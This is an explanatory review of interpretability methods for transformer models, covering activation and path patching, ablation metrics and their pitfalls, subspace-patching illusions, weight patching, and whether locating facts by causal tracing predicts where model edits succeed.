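Adding noise to the subject's vectors, as Meng and colleagues did, saves the trouble of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of facts and GPT-2 XL, and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, recovery had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that MLP blocks in this part of the network recall facts. With replaced subjects, the peak was much less prominent. Across different settings, the noise method's peak was two to five times as high. (The difference doesn't always go this way. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper result.)

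Noise seems to disrupt the network's mechanism as well as remove information. On clean prompts of the Mary and John task, the name mover heads direct an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. They attended just as strongly to the newly correct name after a name was replaced, but noise split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, recovery was complete after replacement (1.04) but only 0.49 after noise.

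Noise also made a helpful head look harmful. Head 10 of layer 0 detects repeated names and receives the noisy vectors almost directly. When the metric was probability, the head's measured effect was negative in the experiment that added noise but not in the one that replaced names.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible, and later work, including *MIB*, has mostly done this. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers now rarely use noise, partly because the model can sometimes still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker.

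### Metrics and windows

Measuring the effect of a patch by probability can hide components that work against the correct answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small, the *negative name movers*, lower the logit of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Head 10 of layer 11 lowered it by 0.022, which was less than the roughly 0.027 needed for detection, but the head was detected when they measured logit difference instead. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was about 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability.

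Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference for exploratory work. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. But the logit difference has a serious weakness in denoising. The corrupted network strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply breaks the network will move the logit difference towards zero. In the earlier example, the metric was 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. A patch that left the network with no preference between the names would score

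$$\frac{0-(-3.0)}{3.0-(-3.0)}=0.5$$

without supplying any information about the right answer. Noising has the corresponding problem, since breaking the clean run would count as half the maximum effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately. If the patch restores information, the correct answer should gain, and not only because the wrong one has lost. A size-matched null is another suitable control, with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations as the vector to scramble.

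Patching several layers together can make an effect look more concentrated than it is. Meng and colleagues restored a sliding window of neighbouring layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and summing the effects over the same window. For windows of three, five and ten MLP blocks, joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The layers may together complete a computation that none of them can do alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. Either way, the result can't be attributed to the window's central layer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

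These experiments used language models with up to 6 billion parameters and patched only in the denoising direction. The arithmetic behind the metric problems applies to any model, but the gap between corruption methods may well be larger or smaller in newer models.

### Patching part of an activation

Researchers often want to know which direction within a component's output carries a property. They can patch only that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a unit vector $v$, the activation on prompt B becomes

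$$a_B+\big(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this edit can change the answer through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The second can change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Let $a_A=(1,0)$ and $a_B=(-1,0)$. Copying the whole activation from A into B has no effect, because the second entry stays at zero. Now patch only along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

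$$(-1,0)+\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second entry is now 1, and the output changes as if the network had used this component to tell the prompts apart. The direction $v$ mixes a *disconnected* part, which varies with the prompt but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* part, which has an effect but doesn't vary. Patching along $v$ uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part. An algorithm that searches for directions with a strong effect can easily find such mixtures.

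Makelov and colleagues report that this happens in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. A direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They also found it in factual recall, and argue that it is likely in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. However, they found another direction elsewhere in the model for the same task and confirmed it with further experiments. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

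Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and patching along what remains. If the effect shrinks a lot, they consider the direction illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network from the original paper. On input $x$, the network has hidden units $(x,0,x)$ and output weights $(0,2,1)$, so the third unit carries the signal and the output is $x$.

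Patching the third unit from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ raises the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the direction $(0,0,1)$ has a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, since $2\times(-0.4)+1\times0.8=0$. Patching along the remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that both groups consider correct.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the unedited model solved the task in 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in the logit difference, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same.

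The counterexample shows that a direction can't be dismissed just because it has a large disconnected part. But a successful patch still may not identify information the network uses, as the two-entry example above shows. Patching the entire component is a simple additional check. If this has no effect but patching one direction within the component does, the experimenter should suspect a dormant pathway or two signals that normally cancel. Sweeps over whole heads and MLP blocks avoid this problem within a component, but it can still occur between components, when one head's output normally cancels another's and the experimenter patches only one of them.

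### Paths and weights

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads its output. *Path patching* limits the change to one receiving component, while the others receive the original value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that path patching can distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A can have the same effect in both circuits, but patching just the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

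The additional detail requires many more tests, because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, 66 times the number of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches of the residual stream and testing paths only among the components that stand out. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, ordinary patching missed several heads of the published Mary and John circuit, and they conclude that the original researchers needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection to find them all.

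None of these methods shows where training stored an ability, since a head may have a large effect because it collects signals that earlier components produced. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. It copies one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and keeps the prompt the same.

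They measure the result inside the network because following an instruction involves a long answer, not one token. They average the difference in the residual stream between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it, which gives a direction $v$. The metric $F$ is the similarity between the model's activation and $v$. With $M_{\text{base}}^{c}$ for the base model with component $c$'s new weights, the score is

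$$E_w(c)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{trained}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

This measure has the same form as normalised recovery but compares two models instead of two prompts. Sun and colleagues test heads exactly and use a gradient approximation to screen the neurons, which are far more numerous. They describe a hierarchy in which components in early layers supply the signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into an answer.

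Weight patching requires a suitable pair of models, and it can't find an ability's components if further training didn't change their weights. A head that both models use would score zero if its weights were the same in each, just as activation patching misses a computation that both prompts share. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may also differ from the base model in many other ways, so they look for components that consistently help recover the chosen direction.

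### Which method to use

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. That is good advice for a narrow question with a natural pair of prompts. It is less useful for open-ended text, or when the experimenter wants to know whether the network could work without a component. The two methods also work well in sequence. An ablation sweep can find the components that matter on the task, and patching between matched prompts can then show which of them carry a particular distinction.

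The table gives the number of forward passes for 144 heads and 200 prompts or prompt pairs, without the shortcuts for saving compute. Mean ablation also needs runs to compute the averages, and the figure for paths is a minimum.

| Method | Question | Inputs needed | Forward passes | Typical artefact | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | What does the network lose without this component? | Prompts and a metric; reference prompts for the mean | 29,000 | Damage from an unusual replacement value | Broad first sweep; pruning |
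| Resample ablation | Does the output have to match the current prompt? | Prompts and random donors | 29,200 with one donor each | False information from the donor | Broad sweep with realistic values |
| Noising | Does the clean answer depend on this component's share of the difference? | Matched prompt pairs | 29,200 | Backups hide the effect | Finding the steps of a circuit |
| Denoising | Can this component alone restore the answer? | Matched prompt pairs | 29,200 | A broken network looks partly restored | Finding backups and points where information converges |
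| Path patching | Does A act on B directly? | Matched prompt pairs and a shortlist | 1.9 million for all pairs of heads | Mixed inputs that no prompt produces | Working out connections within a known circuit |
| Weight patching | Which component's training produced the difference between two models? | Two models with the same architecture | 29,200 | Other differences between the models | Locating what further training changed |

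## What does a large effect show about a component's role?

Suppose ablating one head in a sweep makes a language model much worse at questions like "What time is it 2 hours after 3:00?" The head may do the addition, but the effect could be just as large if it only carried information about the hour in the question, or about the answer needing to look like a clock time, to later layers.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four claims about a component that papers often treat as one:

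| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the behaviour needs the component | Ablate it and measure the damage | What the component computes |
| Decodability: its activation contains task information | Train a probe on the activation | Whether the model uses that information |
| Ablation reversal: restoring its output repairs the damage | Ablate it, then restore its original output at some token positions of the same prompt | Whether the output carries the computation or something else the answer depends on |
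| Cross-prompt transfer: its activation carries the computation into another prompt | Copy the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation, with controls | How the component produces that activation |

Restoring a component's output at every position would undo the ablation, so the third test is informative only when the experimenter restores some positions and not others. If restoring the output over the question repairs the damage, the model needs the component while it processes the question. If the damage is repaired only by restoring the output over the answer, the component helps produce the answer.

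### Screening heads on five kinds of calculation

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, number comparisons, properties such as odd and even, dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as a control. Each of these six families had 25 prompts built from fixed templates.

The screen zeroed each head at every token position and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. With $E_h(f)$ for the effect of head $h$ on family $f$, it ranked heads by their selectivity:

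$$s_h=E_h(\text{target})-\max_{f\neq\text{target}}E_h(f)$$

A head with an effect of 0.30 nats on arithmetic and at most 0.05 on any other family has a selectivity of 0.25. Quirke then combined the top heads into sets of up to five. Of the 18 combinations of model and family, 13 had a set of five heads whose joint ablation mainly damaged the target family. Two sets also damaged other families considerably, and three failed the test. Ablating Mistral's arithmetic heads, for example, had an effect of 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 on another family.

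As a check, Quirke ablated random groups of heads and used a sparse regression to estimate which heads mattered. The regression found the main arithmetic head in Qwen and the main digits head in Llama, but did not recover every set of five. This only partly confirms the result, although such regressions often miss individual heads.

Whether an effect looks selective can depend on the metric. Head 12 of layer 23 dominated Qwen's arithmetic set, and ablating it alone lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.259 nats. When Quirke had the model write out its answers, the same ablation reduced the share of correct ones by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on the control families, mostly on clock times. By that measure, the head is not specific to arithmetic. Restoring its output at the answer's positions repaired all the damage, while restoring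 it over the question repaired 2%, so the head seems to help produce the answer rather than determine which calculation is done.

A simple classifier could also tell which family a prompt belonged to from the outputs of each set of five selected heads, with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. However, it did as well or better with random heads from the same layers, so this information about the task is not specific to the selected heads.

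The family can be readable even when the particular operation isn't. The outputs of Mistral's five comparison heads together identified the family with an accuracy of 0.913. But the top-ranked of these heads, tested alone, distinguished the five kinds of comparison with an accuracy of only 0.04, when guessing would give about 0.2. Quirke still counts this head as decodable. But it may have had little information about the operation to transfer, so its failure in the next test isn't surprising.

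### Copying a calculation into another prompt

Qwen's clock-time questions looked like a good case for a head with a specific role. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. No other family lost more than 0.486 nats. The top-ranked head was head 0 of layer 0. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage from ablating it, and restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 0.06. (For the whole set of five, restoring the prompt positions repaired 0.72 of the 1.875 nats.)

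Quirke then copied this head's activation from a question that required addition into one that required subtraction. In an invented example, the first question could be "2 hours after 3:00" (answer 5:00) and the second "2 hours before 3:00" (answer 1:00). If the activation carried the instruction to add, copying it into the second question should push the model towards 5:00.

The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. But it rose by 1.338 nats in the *same-computation control*, where both prompts asked for the same operation and so there was no operation to switch. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones in an impossible format. The activation therefore seems to have carried over general features of the source prompt, and the rise of 1.209 nats is no evidence that it carried addition.

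Two further controls rule out other explanations. The *same-answer control* uses prompts that require different operations but have the same answer, to test whether the patch merely promotes a familiar answer. A random perturbation of matched size tests for general disturbance. On Mistral's comparison questions, copying five heads lowered the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 0.730 to 0.645. This could look like a successful switch, but the share fell further in the same-answer control, from 0.725 to 0.600.

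The other heads that mattered mainly during the prompt also failed to transfer the operation:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer after copying (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
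| Llama, comparisons | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved similarly) |

### How much does a failed transfer show?

A failed transfer could mean that the head doesn't carry the operation, or that the test can't detect it. Quirke used two positive controls to distinguish these possibilities. The first was a *function vector*, a direction averaged from examples of a task, which earlier work had shown can make a model perform that task. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head transfers all had to override an explicit instruction like this, so this control doesn't show that the test would work for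 them.

For the second control, Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer to add and subtract modulo 10. One copy stored the operation compactly in the residual stream. In that copy, an edit raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest random edit of the same size reached 0.33. The other two copies did not form such a state, so they provided no test of the method. The successful edit also changed a direction in the residual stream of a tiny model, not an attention head in a large one.

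Redundancy is another possible explanation. Copying one head's activation into the subtraction prompt leaves the word "before" in place, and every other head that reads it still signals subtraction. This resembles denoising one half of an AND circuit, which restores nothing even though the circuit needs that half. A component could therefore have a specific role without being able to switch the computation by itself.

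Quirke therefore concludes only that the four kinds of evidence can disagree, not that the models lack a transferable representation of the operation. The full transfer test, with its matched controls, covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation family. It did not include MLP blocks, and most of the results for heads lack confidence intervals.

A later experiment on Qwen gives a firmer null result for a direction in the residual stream. It used problems such as $(a\pm b)\times c$ and tried to switch the inner operation by adding a direction that separates plus from minus. None of 32 attempts in either direction produced the answer for the other operation. With no successes in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

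$$1-0.025^{1/n}$$

which is 0.109 for $n=32$. A high success rate is therefore unlikely for that direction at that layer. The edit hardly affected the model's output in one of the two directions, however, so that half of the result is weaker.

### Heads that matter beyond the prompts that selected them

A component's importance can generalise even if its activations don't transfer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected attention heads using strings of letters, then tested whether the same heads mattered for questions in ordinary English.

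The letter prompts varied how often B and C appeared. One string had 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, for example, and another had 150 Bs, 50 Cs and 50 As. Li and colleagues measured how much this change moved the logit difference between two possible answer words. Neither answer was correct, so the *count effect* $\Delta$ was simply the model's response to the letters. They scored a set of heads $H$ in two ways:

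$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}(H)|}{|\Delta|}\qquad\qquad \text{recovery}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma(H)|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after zeroing the heads at the last token. $\Gamma$ is the shift in the logit difference when the heads receive their average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts. For example, if the count effect is 2.0, and ablation reduces it to 0.5 while patching shifts the logit difference by 1.6, then removal is 0.75 and recovery is 0.80. Recovery also falls if patching shifts the logit difference by more than the count effect. The search added one head at a time to maximise the average of the two scores, so it did not favour heads whose removal merely disrupted the network.

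In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect, depending on the order of the letters. The heads also affected responses to counts that the search had not used.

In the English test, the model read 16 reports about two opposite states. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both counted as support for "open". Li and colleagues balanced the direct and negated forms so that counting the words "open" and "closed" would not help. The model then answered yes or no when asked whether one state had more support than the other, and it was correct 77.2% of the time.

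| Eight heads ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Selected on letter strings with yes/no answers | 8.2 |
| Selected on the English task | 15.2 |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.8 |

Heads selected on letter strings therefore matter for the English task, with a little over half the effect of heads selected on that task directly. In an expanded version with more kinds of states and new paraphrases, intervening on heads selected on letter strings lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. These averages have no confidence intervals, and the original comparison also lacks the bootstrap intervals that the study's own criterion required.

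This is evidence that the heads are necessary for two quite different kinds of prompt, which is stronger than a large effect on one template. It does not establish what the heads do, because both tasks end with "yes" or "no". The heads might weigh the evidence, or they might only help turn a result into one of those words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these possibilities.

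Some of their other results suggest that the heads help produce the answer. Zeroing the heads' outputs at the letters, instead of at the last token, removed no more than 6% of the count effect. The heads aren't tied to a single pair of answer words, but their effect seems to depend on the words. Zeroing heads selected using "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the possible answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog".

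Li and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter on a new task, and did not copy activations from letter strings into English prompts. Quirke tested whether an activation could change which computation another prompt receives. A head might pass the first test and fail the second, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### When removing "regulatory" heads changes nothing

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* starts instead with attention heads that appear to have a meaningful role and tests whether removing them matters. It studies Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's genes in order of activity. Some biologists use attention between genes in such models as a guide to which genes regulate which others.

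The study ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. It then ablated the top-ranked heads and measured how well the model's attention-derived scores predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a responding gene scores higher than a non-responding one, so 0.5 is chance.

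| Edit | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Zero the top 5 or top 10 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Zero the top 20 | 0.703 |
| Zero the top 50 | 0.701 |
| Zero 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Zero the bottom 5 | 0.706 |
| Make the attention of the top 5 or top 10 uniform | 0.704, 0.703 |
| Zero all 18 heads of layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Zero the MLP block of layer 15, or of layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |

None of the changes for the top-ranked heads was statistically significant, while the drop for 20 random heads was small but highly significant. The edits did change the model's internal activations, and zeroing the "regulatory" heads changed its logits 23 times as much as zeroing random heads. The study concludes that the useful signal is spread throughout the network rather than concentrated in a few heads.

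Some of these results may have a simpler explanation. The baseline of 0.704 equals the study's score for attention read from layer 13. If the ablation tests also read the score there, the last two edits in the table could not have changed it, because they come after layer 13 has computed its attention. That would explain why the scores did not move at all, and it might also explain why random heads mattered more. The top "regulatory" heads probably lie mostly in later layers, where the match with the database was best on average, while random heads may be spread over all layers. Checking that an edit changes activations or logits can't detect this problem, so the experimenter also has to confirm that the edit can affect the measured quantity.

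As the paper states, the study had no decisive positive control with known regulatory links. The results still show that attention matching a known biological relationship is weak evidence that a head is necessary, but they don't show whether Geneformer uses these heads for something the metric doesn't measure.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers have often used a component's effect to decide where to change a model. Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to find the layers that seemed to recall a fact. This method adds noise to a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and restores parts of the network. Their editing method, ROME, then changed the weights of an MLP block in one of those layers to make the model give a different answer.

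Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing actually predicts the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with a *rewrite score*, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

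Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If a fact were easiest to change where tracing locates it, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

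ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation in edit success to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and edit success was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is the goal closest to what tracing itself does.

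Tracing and editing may answer different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry the information during a forward pass. Since information builds up over many layers, an edit elsewhere may override it. This conclusion covers only short factual prompts and two models from before 2023.

Later work has mostly supported the warning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies found the same weak relationship in other models, and uses gradients to choose the layer instead. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

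The relationship between tracing effects and editing success may also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were the best to edit (rank correlation 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. These figures compare whole layers. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps in editing that fact, so the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't overturn their result.

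Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give a more substantial reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that a component's measured effect on the output is a poor guide to editing. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, restricting an edit to components chosen by this measure often worked no better than updating the whole model. They then looked for the MLP layers that add a fact to the representation of its subject, before later components turn it into an answer. For facts about athletes, for example, they trained probes to recover each person's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

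Edits to these layers held up better when Guo and colleagues rephrased the question as multiple choice or tried to retrain the model on the old facts. They expected this because an edit to the later components can block one way of expressing a fact while leaving the fact in the residual stream. Locating a mechanism can therefore help with editing, but researchers have to locate the step they want to change and test the edit on more than the original prompt.

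The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a behaviour's location, is also unreliable. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) began with the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads from which probes could best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding to each head a direction computed from its activations made the model more truthful, and the same method worked much less well on random heads. These initial results looked like good evidence that the selected heads had a special role.

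They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and the difference almost disappeared. Random sets often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention output projections throughout the model. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five each allowed an equally effective edit on its own, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

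A trained edit can introduce behaviour that the head did not previously support. Zero and mean ablation are less likely to do this because their replacement values are not trained to produce a chosen answer. A study that uses a trained edit as evidence for a head's role should also train edits for random heads with the same data and effort, because comparison with untrained or poorly fitted edits can make an ordinary head look special.
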